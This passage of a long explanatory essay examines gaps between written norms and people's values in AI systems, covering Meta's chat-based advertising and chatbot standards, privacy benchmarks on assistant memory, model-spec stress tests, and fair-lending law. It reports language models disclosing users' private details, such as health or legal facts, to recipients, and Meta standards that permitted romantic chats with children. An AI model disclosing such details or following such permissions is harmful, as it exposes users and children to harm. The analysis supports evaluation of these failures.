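- **Emotional responses.** People could report whether they find enforcement fair and how much of a burden it is.

Looking for broken norms does little to help find gaps like the one in the listening-car example, because the harm can occur without anyone breaking a norm. Deliberate tests have the same limitation, since a passenger cannot test a rule that doesn't exist. Challenges, falling trust and reports of unfairness are more promising signs, but only if people know what is happening to them.

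Designers would combine this evidence into indices of misalignment. One would measure how far each person's actions satisfy both their values and the norms. Another would cover groups and the whole system while allowing for differences between majority and minority values. A third would track whether misalignment was rising, stable or fluctuating. Ajmeri and colleagues also want to locate two tipping points. The first comes when a shift in values is large enough to force a change in the norms, perhaps after people lose confidence that an organisation can keep them secure. The second comes when a successful norm changes what people value.

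Almost none of this has been built. Ajmeri and colleagues present six research challenges but no system, formula or experiment. The first challenge is that no common representation exists for norms, which people usually write down, and values, which researchers often have to infer from behaviour. Without one, nobody can calculate the indices needed to tell how close a system is to a tipping point. Ajmeri and colleagues suggest estimating these points with simulations and models from game theory. They also want designers to study the timing of changes to norms, which become irrelevant if they change too slowly and leave people unable to coordinate if they change too fast.

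A system can move towards equilibrium if an organisation revises its norms or if its members reconsider their values, which Ajmeri and colleagues call value reflection. They want software agents to prompt this reflection when a person repeatedly finds it impossible to satisfy both the norms and her values. It could be useful, for instance if someone discovers that she cares less about privacy than she had assumed. But an index of alignment would also improve if passengers stopped caring about privacy because objecting had never achieved anything, as seems to have happened to some of the domestic workers in Jordan. Ajmeri and colleagues say that reflection should not undermine autonomy or pluralism, but the index alone would not show whether it had.

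### Proxies, silence and averages

Nobody can measure privacy or fairness directly, so designers measure something else, such as the number of objections. That number can fall because a company has become better at hiding what it does, as Target did with its baby advertisements. Designers are more likely to be misled when software searches for rules that maximise a score, because it may find rules that raise the score without serving the value. A more thorough search is more likely to find such rules.

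Researchers have no standard set of measures. Osman and d'Inverno (2024) write in *A Computational Framework for Human Values* that, despite growing work on value alignment, nobody had proposed a foundational computational model of human values before theirs. Designers can reduce the risk by using several measures that would fail in different ways. For the listening car, these might be the number of objections, the amount of speech the company keeps, and how accurately an outside tester can guess passengers' illnesses from the advertisements they see. Disguising the advertisements would reduce the number of objections but not the amount of speech kept.

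Complaints also miss any harm that the victim doesn't notice. Suppose the car uses passengers' conversation for advertising on all 950 compliant rides, and every passenger would mind if they knew, but only one in five finds out. That produces the 190 objections. On the other 50 rides, the company breaks a norm and has to notify everyone, and one in five minds, which produces the 10. The objection rate is 20 per cent in both groups, but the share of rides with a passenger who would mind is 100 per cent in the first and 20 per cent in the second. Software that derived rules from these records would label 760 of the harmful rides as good, and would therefore reject any rule that forbade what happened on them.

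The company could correct for this by auditing 50 compliant rides chosen at random. It would tell the passengers exactly what the car recorded and how the company used it, then ask whether they object. This costs more than counting complaints, and an outside auditor would be more convincing because the company may not want to hear the answer. The audit would still miss people who were not in the car, such as a neighbour whose illness the passengers had discussed.

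Even when everyone reports honestly, averages can hide a harmed minority, as they could in the survey of parents about connected toys. Sierra and colleagues calculate alignment for each agent separately before combining the scores, so information about a minority is lost only when the scores are averaged. Barez and Torr acknowledge that choosing a utilitarian or an egalitarian way of combining preferences can greatly affect the result.

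The lowest scores help designers find gaps, but they are a poor basis for deciding what to do about those gaps. If designers decided by the lowest score, a single passenger who hated all microphones could stop a car from detecting calls for help.

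## Language models that follow their written rules

A company that runs a language model needs rules for what it may do with people's messages and rules for what the model may write. Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, had problems with both kinds in 2025.

### Advertising based on conversations with an AI

On 1 October 2025, Meta announced that it would use people's conversations with its AI features to choose the posts and advertisements they see. The change took effect on 16 December and covers spoken and typed messages. Meta (2025) gave the example of someone who chats with its assistant about hiking and later sees advertisements for hiking boots. Over a billion people were using the assistant each month.

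This is close to what Chopra and Singh's carmaker does, except that the users are talking to Meta's own software and Meta told them about the change in advance. Meta also promised not to show people advertisements based on conversations about their health, religion, politics, sexual orientation, ethnic origin, philosophical beliefs or trade union membership. For example, a remark to the assistant about a bad knee should not lead to an advertisement for a clinic.

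Storyboard18's *Meta to use AI chats to power ads, starting December 16* (2025), which cites Reuters, reports that users could adjust their advertising preferences but could not opt out. It adds that the change did not apply in the UK, the EU or South Korea. Meta said only that it was starting in "most regions" and hoped to extend the change everywhere. It did not explain the exclusions, but the GDPR's restrictive default may account for the EU's. American users depend mainly on Meta's terms, state law and the FTC for protection.

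EPIC, an American privacy group, asked the FTC to suspend the practice, noting that an FTC order forbids Meta to misrepresent how private it keeps users' information. Meta launched its AI features in September 2023 but did not disclose this use of conversations until two years later. The case is a violation if EPIC is right that this breaches the order, and otherwise a gap for every user who objects. A critic quoted by Fortune (2025) worried that advertising gives Meta another reason to keep people talking to its chatbots. Meta replied that its protections for teenagers also apply to conversations with its AI.

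The list of excluded topics also misses conversations that only imply a sensitive topic. A woman who asks the assistant to compare prams is talking about shopping, but her question is as strong a sign of pregnancy as anything in Target's purchase records. Meta's promise also covers only advertisements, so it does not rule out using a conversation about an illness to recommend a group or a post.

### Meta's standards for its chatbots

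In August 2025, Reuters reported on an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages that told staff and contractors which chatbot outputs to treat as acceptable. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved it. It allowed chatbots to have romantic or sensual conversations with children and to write a paragraph arguing that black people are less intelligent than white people. Meta confirmed the document was genuine but said the passages about children were mistaken and inconsistent with its policies. It removed those passages after Reuters asked about them. Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation the day after the report.

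Unlike the listening car, a chatbot that followed these standards had a strong permission. The standards explicitly addressed conversations with children but drew the line in the wrong place. If Meta was right that the passages contradicted its other policies, the chatbots would have broken one of its rules by following another. But a reviewer who used the document to check a chatbot's output would have approved that output.

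The document also noted that acceptable outputs were not necessarily ideal or even preferable. There is nothing wrong with setting a minimum, but it becomes dangerous when a company trains and tests a model against it and then treats a perfect score as evidence that the model behaves well.

### Why removing names is not enough

Many privacy rules for AI systems require them to remove names, addresses and other identifiers. This protects people when a document goes to strangers, but does little when an AI assistant writes to someone who already knows whom the message is about. If an assistant tells a manager that "a member of your team" will miss Tuesday's meeting for chemotherapy, and only one person is missing, the manager will know who it is even without her name.

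*AgentPrivArena* (2026) sets out three tests for each item in a message: whether it identifies somebody other than the user, whether the recipient has a legitimate reason to receive it, and whether the task could be completed without it. Suppose a tenant asks her assistant to email the landlord about a broken boiler, and the landlord has asked for the details of the plumber who inspected it.

| Item in the email | Identifies someone else? | Suitable for the landlord? | Necessary? |
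|---|---|---|---|
| The boiler has stopped working | No | Yes | Yes |
| The plumber's name and number | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The tenant is off work with depression | No | No | No |
| The tenant is seeing friends on Saturday | No | Yes | No |

A rule against identifying other people would remove the plumber's number, which the landlord needs, but leave in the mention of depression, which is none of his business. The suitability test would keep the number and remove the depression, but only if someone can judge what a landlord should know. *Say Something Else* (2026) argues that fixed filters cannot make this judgement for AI agents and users cannot be expected to list every sensitive detail beforehand.

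### CIMemories

Assistants now remember facts from earlier conversations, which gives them far more to disclose. In *CIMemories*, Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models use such memories appropriately. They created ten fictional people, with an average of 147 facts about each, on subjects such as health, money, legal problems and relationships. Each person had about 46 tasks, such as applying for a loan or negotiating a lease. The model received all the facts and had to write a message to the recipient named in the task.

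The same fact may be necessary for one task and unsuitable for another. The researchers had GPT-5 label the facts from the standpoint of three kinds of people: one who distrusts organisations with personal data, one who weighs costs and benefits, and one who is mostly unconcerned. They kept a label only if all the judgements agreed. On average, about 7 facts were necessary for a task and 84 were unsuitable, and the researchers left the remaining 56 or so out of the scoring.

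They report two measures. Completeness is the average share of necessary facts that the model includes. Violation@n is the share of facts that the model reveals at least once in a task where it should withhold them, when it writes n messages for each task. One disclosure is enough, because the recipient cannot unlearn it. If a model has a probability p of revealing a fact in any one message, and the messages are independent, the probability that it does so at least once in n messages is

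1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each message independently has a 5 per cent chance of disclosing private information, the chance of at least one disclosure is 23 per cent after five messages and 92 per cent after fifty. A model that seems to protect privacy in a single test may therefore disclose a great deal over a year of use. GPT-5 had inappropriately revealed 0.1 per cent of the facts after one task and 9.6 per cent after 40. When it wrote five messages for each task, the figure was 25.1 per cent.

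| Model | Violation@5 | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.8% | 44.0% |
| GPT-5 | 25.1% | 56.6% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 44.4% | 59.1% |
| Qwen-3 32B | 69.1% | 57.6% |

GPT-4o revealed the fewest unsuitable facts, but it also left out more necessary facts than any other model. Both measures matter because a model that wrote nothing would reveal no unsuitable facts.

Some disclosures were strange. One message to a landlord about a lease disclosed that the tenant's nursing licence had been suspended, and another to a benefits office included a divorce case number. More typically, the models picked the right subject but said too much about it. GPT-5 gave a financial aid office most of the financial facts the office needed and some it didn't.

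The basic prompt told the model to consider the memories and write a complete message, but it contained no privacy rule. A model that mentioned the nursing licence therefore broke no instruction, which makes the disclosure a gap in the strict sense. When Mireshghallah and colleagues added a rule telling GPT-5 to include the absolute minimum and put privacy first, it disclosed fewer unsuitable facts but also fewer necessary ones.

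The figures have several weaknesses. GPT-5 supplied the labels and was also one of the models tested. The judge, another language model, counted a fact as revealed only if the message stated it in full, so hints did not count. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) objects that many of the memories make sense only alongside others, and that much of the released dataset lacks labels, which makes the results hard to reproduce.

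The models are also old. Training aimed at this problem can help even a small model. *It Takes Two* (2026) reports a method that kept such a model's Violation@5 below 5 per cent over 48 tasks, compared with about 26 per cent before training.

### Newer models and shared assistants

*PiSAs* (Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models in 265 workplace scenarios where several people share an AI system. Each scenario has a written policy that determines the correct decision, and the system can always reach that decision without using unsuitable information. For example, to schedule a meeting, the system needs to know that an employee is unavailable from ten to eleven, but not that she is seeing a doctor.

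In the simplest version, one model sees everything and first summarises the facts relevant to the decision. An unsuitable fact in any of three attempts at this summary counts as a violation. All the models had instructions to give privacy high priority.

| Model | Unsuitable facts included | Necessary facts included | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 19.3% | 90.6% | 76.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24.8% | 97.0% | 73.7% |
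| Kimi K3 | 36.5% | 97.9% | 78.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 40.3% | 98.7% | 83.3% |

These rates are not comparable with those from CIMemories because the tasks and counting methods differ. They also measure what the model passes to its next step, and some of that may not reach another person.

How often GPT-5.6 Sol included a personal fact depended heavily on the kind of fact. It included 0.2 per cent of those with no bearing on the task, 35.7 per cent of the private details attached to a necessary fact, such as the reason for an absence, and 42.9 per cent of the facts that looked relevant but that the policy did not use. A rule against including personal facts with no bearing on the task would therefore prevent little, and the hard cases are details attached to something the recipient needs.

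Giving each employee a separate agent, with access only to that employee's information, reduced the violations. When these agents consulted one another directly, GPT-6 Astra's violation rate fell to 11.9 per cent, but it made the correct decision only 41.9 per cent of the time. Adding memory to such a system with GPT-5.6 Sol reduced unsuitable disclosures in the messages between agents, but more information ended up in memory that the wrong employees' agents could read. Monitoring only the messages would therefore have suggested that privacy had improved.

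Memory can also combine harmless facts, as the retailer's records did. *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who mentions the date of an appointment in one conversation and a booking code in another. A directory entry in a third shows that the code refers to a counselling programme at a particular clinic. No single conversation reveals that the user is having counselling, so a filter that checked each one would find nothing to remove. The researchers built 288 cases of this kind and gave the model an ordinary task that did not require the secret. Depending on which of six memory systems it used, the model stated the full secret in at least two of three attempts in 5.9 to 13.9 per cent of cases. These figures come from a small model, and larger ones may do better or worse.

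### Disagreement among models

These benchmarks require someone to decide beforehand which disclosures are unsuitable. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, look for problems in a company's written rules without knowing the right answer. If the rules settle a question, models trained on them should answer it similarly. When their answers differ, the rules may be ambiguous or contradictory, or may not cover the question.

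Zhang and colleagues started with 3,307 values that an earlier study had found in real conversations with Anthropic's Claude models. They drew 150,000 random pairs and had language models write a request for each pair that puts the two values in conflict. In one, a user wants a paragraph telling his board that moving to the cloud will definitely save 50 per cent, with no caveats. The researchers also had each request rewritten to favour one value or the other. After removing failures, they had more than 410,000 requests.

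Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests. Another model scored each answer from 0 to 6 on how strongly it favoured each value. The disagreement on a request is the larger of two standard deviations:

D = max(SD of the scores for value 1, SD of the scores for value 2)

Suppose six models write the paragraph as asked and score 5 for following the user's instructions, while the other six add caveats and score 2. The mean is 3.5 and every score is 1.5 from it, so the standard deviation is 1.5. If the scores for the second value are closer together, D is 1.5, which is the threshold Zhang and colleagues set for high disagreement. More than 70,000 requests produced substantial disagreement among most of the models.

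To see whether disagreement pointed to faults in the rules, the researchers checked answers from five OpenAI models against the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. Three models from different companies judged the answers, and an answer failed if most of them considered it non-compliant or could not tell.

| 1,000 requests drawn from | All five pass | At least one fails | All five fail |
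|---|---|---|---|
| All requests | 76.1% | 23.9% | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among the twelve models | 39.3% | 60.7% | 3.6% |
| High disagreement among OpenAI's models | 17.9% | 82.1% | 5.1% |

The middle column is weak evidence, since five very different answers are more likely to include a bad one regardless of the rules. The last column is stronger evidence, because when the answers vary widely and all of them fail, there may be no answer that satisfies the rules. Zhang and colleagues found such contradictions. For example, a model might have to assume that a user has good intentions and also withhold information that could be dangerous, so it would break one principle by answering and another by refusing.

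The first column matters most for finding gaps. The judges accepted every answer to 17.9 per cent of the requests that divided OpenAI's models. In one of these requests, a user in a dangerous situation asked how to build a weapon for self-defence. All the models refused to explain how to make a firearm, but only some suggested other ways to stay safe. Under the Model Spec, these answers were equally good, although a frightened user would prefer the ones with suggestions. Still, a company may deliberately leave its models some freedom, so a person has to read these cases before calling any of them a gap.

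The judges also often disagreed with one another. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.42, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. One request was for a home-school science course that left out evolution and climate change. One judge found the resulting course compliant because it contained nothing false, while another objected that leaving out established science was itself inaccurate. Rule writers can use such disagreements to find words that need defining.

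Disagreement cannot reveal a harm that every model causes. If all twelve models would use a passenger's conversation to advertise to her, D would be zero. Models trained on similar text may well share blind spots, and models trained on the same faulty rule should agree because they have learned it. If Meta had compared only its own chatbots, it might have found them unanimous about romantic conversations with children. A comparison with other companies' models would probably have exposed the problem, provided someone had generated the request. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their collection underrepresents seriously dangerous biological and chemical requests, because the models used to write it often refused to produce them.

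Differences between companies may also reflect different policies, and differences between a large and a small model may reflect ability. The method is best used to choose a few thousand cases for people to read.

### Firm rules or stated reasons

A company can respond to gaps by writing more rules, or by telling the model what the rules are for and relying on its judgement in cases they don't cover. Anthropic leans towards the second approach in the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) explains that the constitution describes clear rules as predictable and easy to evaluate, but warns that they "fail to anticipate every situation". Anthropic prefers judgement for most matters because it can adapt to new situations, and the company gives reasons for much of what it asks. OpenAI's Model Spec, which the company has revised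 since Zhang and colleagues tested it, relies more on specific rules, with worked examples and an order of priority among instructions from OpenAI, developers and users.

The two approaches differ in degree. Anthropic also lists a few things Claude must never do, such as helping someone build weapons capable of mass casualties. The Model Spec explains many of its rules and tells models to respect the spirit of instructions as well as the letter.

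The main advantage of a firm rule is that outsiders can check it. To test Meta's promise about health, for example, a researcher could open two new accounts, discuss an illness with the assistant on one of them, and compare the advertisements. If Meta had promised only to use conversations "respectfully", no experiment could show that it had broken its word. Firm rules also make an assistant more predictable, which matters to users because they have to decide what to tell it before they know how it will judge the matter. Lawmakers face the same choice between precise rules and open-ended standards.

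A rule can also do harm when a model follows it exactly. Nguyen, Kok-Shun and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Norm*, give the example of a system that obeys "be honest" by revealing a friend's secret. *Capable but Careless* (2026) includes a set of privacy checks for AI agents, one of which forbids them to use anything from a private note unless the user has mentioned it. Compliance is easy to verify, but suppose a parent asks an agent to order a birthday cake, and a private note records a nut allergy that the parent hasn't mentioned. To follow the rule, the agent would have to leave the child's allergy out of the order. Another check requires only that the content be appropriate for the recipient. It would allow the agent to tell the baker about the allergy, but people might disagree about whether an agent had complied.

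The results from PiSAs are discouraging for approaches that rely on a model's judgement. The models had a clear statement of what mattered and still passed on many private details. GPT-5.6 Sol did much better when Gupta and colleagues marked each private detail and supplied a version of the necessary fact that left it out. Guidance that specific works, but whoever writes it has to know the case in advance, and giving models reasons was supposed to remove that need.

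Little direct evidence shows that giving reasons improves a model's behaviour in cases its rules do not cover. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* claims only that a constitution favouring judgement should "in principle" cope better with change. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) describes a more controlled comparison of three constitutions with the same five rules, including "Avoid Harm" and "Be Honest". One gives no reasons. Another tells the model to follow the rules because its constitution assigns them. The third derives four of the rules from the remaining one, which is to be pro-America. The researchers train models on these constitutions, check how well they have learned them, and then reward the models for misbehaving.

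This design can separate the effect of a reason from that of the rule itself. Comparing Claude with ChatGPT cannot, because those models differ in many other ways. But the design tests whether a model keeps following its rules under pressure, and a model could follow all five and still handle an unforeseen case badly. Patriotism is also an unusual reason for avoiding harm, so the results may not apply to better reasons.

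In a direct test, researchers would train two copies of a model on the same rules, give only one copy the reasons for them, and then present both with cases the rules do not mention. They would have to count harmful answers and how often a model used a reason to excuse breaking a rule it should have followed.

Until someone runs such a test, the choice between a firm rule and the model's judgement should depend on the case. A firm rule against romantic conversations with children has almost no downside, because no one would defend an exception and a mistake could do serious harm. No list of rules could cover everything that a landlord, an employer or a baker might properly need to know, so in those cases a company has to rely on the model's judgement and keep measuring how often it is wrong.

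## Changing the rules after a gap is found

An organisation that finds a gap has to deal with the harm already done and decide whether to change its rules. Chopra and Singh separate these two tasks in their version of Bostrom and Yudkowsky's lending example.

### A lender without blame

Chopra and Singh call the lender Finn, its mortgage algorithm Algo and the regulator HUD, after the US Department of Housing and Urban Development. When a rejected applicant sues for discrimination, Finn replies that Algo does not use race as a criterion, but an investigation shows that it turns down worthy black applicants.

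HUD considers the results questionable and calls Finn to account. If HUD finds that Finn broke no fair-lending norm, did not know what Algo would do and was not negligent, it absolves Finn but still acts on the results. It can extend the non-discrimination norms to close the loophole, and Finn must then modify Algo or risk breaking them. It can also require lenders to monitor their results and report every quarter. If HUD is still unsure whether the results are acceptable, it can require the monitoring alone.

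Chopra and Singh consider a party accountable if someone else is entitled to demand an explanation from it. Blame is closer to a penalty and comes later, if at all. A patient can hold a hospital accountable for a leak of her records even if an untraceable attacker caused it. The hospital has to explain itself to her, though it may deserve no blame.

Separating accountability from blame makes gaps easier to investigate, because a company that expects a fine for every unforeseen harm has a reason not to look for any. After its first quarterly report shows the same pattern, Finn also knows what Algo does and can no longer plead ignorance. But absolving Finn does not help the applicants it rejected. HUD could ask Finn to reconsider their applications without treating it as a wrongdoer.

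### When the law already covers results

Under the American legal doctrine of disparate impact, a neutral practice can be illegal because of its results. National Law Review's *HUD Proposes Changes to Its Implementation of the Fair Housing Act* (2026) describes the three-part test that HUD adopted for housing in 2013. First, the applicant must prove that a practice has a discriminatory effect. The lender must then prove that it needs the practice to achieve a substantial and legitimate aim. If the lender proves this, the applicant can still win by showing that a less discriminatory practice would achieve the same aim.

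Suppose Algo approves 80 per cent of the white applicants who would repay a loan, but only 60 per cent of the black applicants who would. Finn proves that it needs Algo to keep defaults below 2 per cent. The applicant's expert then shows that a version of Algo that also considers rent payments would approve 80 per cent of the first group and 75 per cent of the second, without increasing defaults. Finn would lose, although it never intended to discriminate.

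The Supreme Court upheld such claims under the Fair Housing Act in 2015, but required a robust causal connection between the lender's policy and the disparity. Federal regulations on credit in general had included an "effects test" since 1977, according to NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*. A real Finn might therefore have broken the law in 2018, when Chopra and Singh published.

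Federal law has since moved closer to the norms in Chopra and Singh's example, which cover only a lender's criteria. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) removed the effects test in a rule issued on 22 April 2026, according to its *12 CFR Part 1002*. The change took effect on 21 July but did not change the Fair Housing Act, according to Mondaq's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement*. The same algorithm with the same results may therefore violate federal law when it decides on mortgages but leave a gap in federal law when it decides on credit cards. Lenders still cannot intentionally use neutral criteria as proxies for race, according to National Law Review's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*. But a lender that discovered a disparity and carried on could argue that it had complied, because knowing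 about a disparity is not the same as intending it.

The law may change again. HUD (2026) has proposed removing its rules on discriminatory effects and leaving the question to the courts. The FTC stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims in August (Berry, 2026, *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*). In September, fourteen state attorneys general said they would keep enforcing civil rights protections, including those in lending (Smith, 2026, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*). Two groups sued in Massachusetts on 29 October over the CFPB's rule, their lawyers announced (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). The CFPB is also defending the rule before a judge in Washington, DC, arguing that its critics mostly disagree with its policy (Perera, 2026, *CFPB Says Anti-Bias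 Rule Rollback Tracks Fair Lending Law*).

*AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, 2025) describes a real case under state law that closely resembles Finn's. The state alleged that the lender, Earnest, had failed to reduce the risk that the AI models it used to assess applicants would disadvantage non-white and non-citizen applicants. Under the settlement, Earnest has to test its lending every year, stop using certain variables and report to the attorney general, according to National Law Review's *Massachusetts AG Settles Student Loan Lender AI Based Fair Lending Violations*. These terms resemble what HUD demands of Finn, except that Earnest also has to pay $2.5 million. The state also alleged that Earnest lacked proper policies and testing, whereas Finn was not negligent.

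### Remedies for the listening car

A regulator could close the gap in the listening car in several ways, with different effects on the passenger's remark about her knee.

| Remedy | Effect on the remark | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A ban on choosing advertisements from cabin speech | It no longer leads to a clinic's advertisement | The company uses it to set fares |
| A purpose limit, allowing the use of speech only for spoken requests and emergencies | The company may not use it for fares either | The company misuses it where outsiders cannot see |
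| Consent from everyone affected | The company may use it only if they all agree | People agree without understanding or without a real choice |
| A microphone that works only while someone holds a button | The company never receives it | Someone is holding the button when she speaks |

The ban is the easiest to check, but it covers only the harm that prompted it. A purpose limit also covers uses that nobody has thought of yet, although a regulator would need access to the company's records to enforce it.

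The button protects people who never get a chance to consent, such as a friend on the car's speakers or a neighbour whom the passengers discuss. But the car can't hear a call for help from someone who cannot reach the button. The restriction also needs to be in the hardware. In Chopra and Singh's transport system, the owner authorises the manufacturer to apply software updates for safety and performance, so an update could remove a restriction that existed only in software.

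Companies use consent more readily than any other remedy, but it is the hardest to make valid. Singh's *Consent as a Foundation for Responsible Autonomy* lists nine conditions for valid consent.

| Condition | What it would mean in the car |
|---|---|
| Visibility | The passenger communicates her agreement |
| Free will | Nobody coerces her |
| Truth | What she believes about the recording is true and complete |
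| Capacity | She is mentally fit to decide |
| Cognition | She believes she is agreeing and intends to |
| Attention | She thinks about the decision |
| Statutes | She meets legal requirements, such as a minimum age |
| Power | The company does not subjugate her |
| Honesty | The company does not mislead her |

A notice saying that anyone who enters the car agrees to be recorded would fail the first condition. Singh cites the political theorist Hanna Pitkin's objection to John Locke, who held that people tacitly consent to a government by living under it. On Locke's view, people who consent and people who do not end up in the same position, so consent makes no difference. A tap on a screen is visible, but a passenger may tap without paying attention. She may also have no other way home at midnight, and Singh doubts that consent from a desperate person is right.

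Singh also distinguishes acting without the necessary consent from acting without believing one has it. If a friend taps "accept" for the passenger, the company wrongs the passenger but may not be to blame, because it believes she consented. Finn similarly harmed its applicants without deserving blame.

Singh writes that, ideally, everyone an action might harm should consent to it. If each of four people in a full car agreed 80 per cent of the time, independently of the others, all four would agree on only 41 per cent of rides (0.8⁴), so the manufacturer would be tempted to ask only the person who booked.

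For advertising, a button and a purpose limit together would therefore protect passengers better than consent, because neither depends on what passengers understand or are able to refuse. Consent is more useful for features that a passenger can decline without losing the ride. Regulators can combine remedies, as the FTC did when it banned some of General Motors' disclosures and required consent for others.

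### Rules and open-ended standards

Lawmakers can also prepare for undiscovered gaps by writing standards as well as rules. Drivers know in advance what a rule such as a 30-mile-an-hour speed limit forbids, but under a standard such as a duty to drive with reasonable care, a court may have to decide after a crash what reasonable care required.

The GDPR contains such a standard, requiring organisations to process personal data fairly as well as lawfully and transparently. Regulators generally take fairness to mean that organisations should not use data in ways that people would not reasonably expect or that harm them without justification. A carmaker with consent could still act unfairly, for instance by using people's remarks about an illness to sell to them when they were most anxious.

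In the United States, Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act treats a practice as unfair if it causes or is likely to cause consumers substantial injury that they cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. A passenger who doesn't know about the recording cannot avoid it, and slightly cheaper rides are a modest benefit. The manufacturer's best defence would be that a well-chosen advertisement does not substantially injure anyone. *Disparate Impact Lives* (Gray, Hall and colleagues, 2025) explains that Massachusetts relied on a similar state standard against Earnest, whose lending it called unfair and deceptive.

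A standard is a specified norm, so conduct that falls short of it was a violation from the start. But the company may learn this only when a court or regulator decides, and until then people can reasonably disagree about whether there is a gap.

The legal economist Louis Kaplow argued in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) that rules take more effort to write and standards take more effort to apply, so rules make sense for conduct that happens often. If cars chose advertisements based on what passengers said during millions of rides, a specific rule would soon save more effort than it took to draft. Until somebody notices the practice, a standard at least gives a regulator something to enforce.

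### The case against closing gaps

People cannot obey a requirement they have no way of knowing. Officials who can declare conduct wrong after the fact can also use that power against people they dislike. NCLA (2026), a legal group that campaigns against the power of federal agencies, objects that HUD's rule allows punishment for housing decisions whose discriminatory effects nobody intended. In ABA Banking Journal's *HUD proposes to remove disparate impact from Fair Housing Act rule* (2026), the American Bankers Association makes the related complaint that the rule confuses courts and endangers necessary, non-discriminatory lending. Even a lender that reviews its criteria before using them can't know what results they will produce.

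Chopra and Singh's procedure largely meets this objection, because HUD punishes nobody for past conduct and applies its new norms only from then on. Standards are harder to defend against it, but regulators can publish guidance and save penalties for companies that ignore a warning, and courts set some limits. Hackers broke into the hotel group Wyndham's systems three times, and in 2015 a federal appeals court rejected the company's argument that it had no fair notice that weak data security could be unfair. In 2018, another appeals court threw out an FTC order against the laboratory LabMD because the order demanded reasonable data security without making clear what the company had to do. A lack of fair notice is a strong reason not to punish Finn, but a much weaker reason to let Algo continue unchanged.

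Gaps in the rules also leave people free to experiment. The CFPB argued that liability for effects discouraged lenders from developing innovative policies, according to Mondaq's *CFPB Significantly Revises Equal Credit Opportunity Act Rule, Regulation B*. Chopra and Singh themselves hold that innovation requires being willing to depart from norms. Closing every gap would let a single stakeholder overrule everyone else, and banning a service after the first complaint might end it before anyone knew how useful it was.

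This is a good reason to leave some gaps open, but not all of them. Leaving a car manufacturer free to experiment can reduce the freedom of passengers, who may guard their words in the car. Holding lenders liable for the effects of their models can also encourage innovation, because it gives them a reason to look for models that identify more of the people who would repay. Where the benefits are uncertain, a regulator can require only monitoring or give a new rule an expiry date. It can also test whether a proposed rule is too restrictive before adopting it.

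Disagreement about values is harder to resolve. HUD adopted its rule on effects in 2013, made claims harder to bring in 2020, largely restored the old rule in 2023 and proposed removing it in 2026. Some people think fairness requires the same criteria for everyone, while others think it also requires attention to who gets the loans. The CFPB and the bankers' association say that liability for effects may push lenders to take race into account. Better data about Algo would not settle this disagreement, so stakeholders need a procedure for choosing norms while they still disagree.

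### Negotiating over norms

*Nova* (Aydoğan, Kafalı and colleagues, 2021) describes one such procedure, in which software negotiates over norms on behalf of one party. Each offer is a set of norms, and the other side can accept it, make a counter-offer or walk away. To make a counter-offer, the software can change a norm's parties, condition, act or type. In the paper's example, a hospital that puts privacy first negotiates over patients' records with a government agency that puts national security first.

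| Turn | Offer | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Agency | The whole agency may see patients' records | Opening offer |
| Hospital | The agency may not see them | Authorisation becomes prohibition |
| Agency | The agency may see them in a national security case | Authorisation returns, with a condition |
| Hospital | One government officer may see them in such a case | Narrower subject |

Each party gives its values weights that add up to 1. The score of a change is

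score = (weights of the values it serves) − (weights of the values it harms)

Suppose the hospital gives privacy a weight of 0.7 and national security 0.3. Narrowing access from the agency to one officer serves privacy but harms national security, so it scores 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 for the hospital. For an agency with the opposite weights, it scores −0.4. The software builds a graph of changes with positive scores and rates each offer by the highest total along any path leading to it. It first aims for a high rating, then lowers its target as the deadline approaches. Among equally rated offers, it chooses the one most like the other side's last offer.

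Aydoğan and colleagues tested the software on 16 computer science students, who played the agency while the software played the hospital. Seven had a strict goal of unconditional access. The other nine had a flexible goal and could accept access for one officer in a national security case. The students also negotiated against a simpler program that conceded one step at a time, regardless of how much time was left.

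| Average result | Strict: Nova | Strict: simpler program | Flexible: Nova | Flexible: simpler program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint score for both sides (0–1) | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Rounds | 8.71 | 11 | 8.56 | 9.78 |
| Students' rating (0–10) | 6.43 | 3.71 | 7.78 | 4.56 |
| Collaboration (1–7) | 4.50 | 3.21 | 4.78 | 3.33 |
| Transparency (1–7) | 4.86 | 4.71 | 4.78 | 4.00 |

Nova's average was better in all ten comparisons, but only three of the differences were significant at the 95 per cent level: the rating, collaboration and transparency scores in the flexible group. According to the paper's summary, Nova produced better agreements in less time, but neither the joint scores nor the number of rounds differed significantly. Three students in each group reached no agreement with the simpler program, which lowered its joint scores. The experiment suggests that people may prefer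 an opponent that takes account of their values, but it is too small to show that Nova produces better norms.

The patients whose records were at stake took no part in the negotiation. The hospital cared about their privacy only because the researchers gave it that priority, and the students pursued the goals in their instructions. If a car's owner and its manufacturer negotiated in the same way, they could reach an agreement that suited them both but left the passengers worse off. The protocol allows more than two parties, so a passengers' representative could take part.

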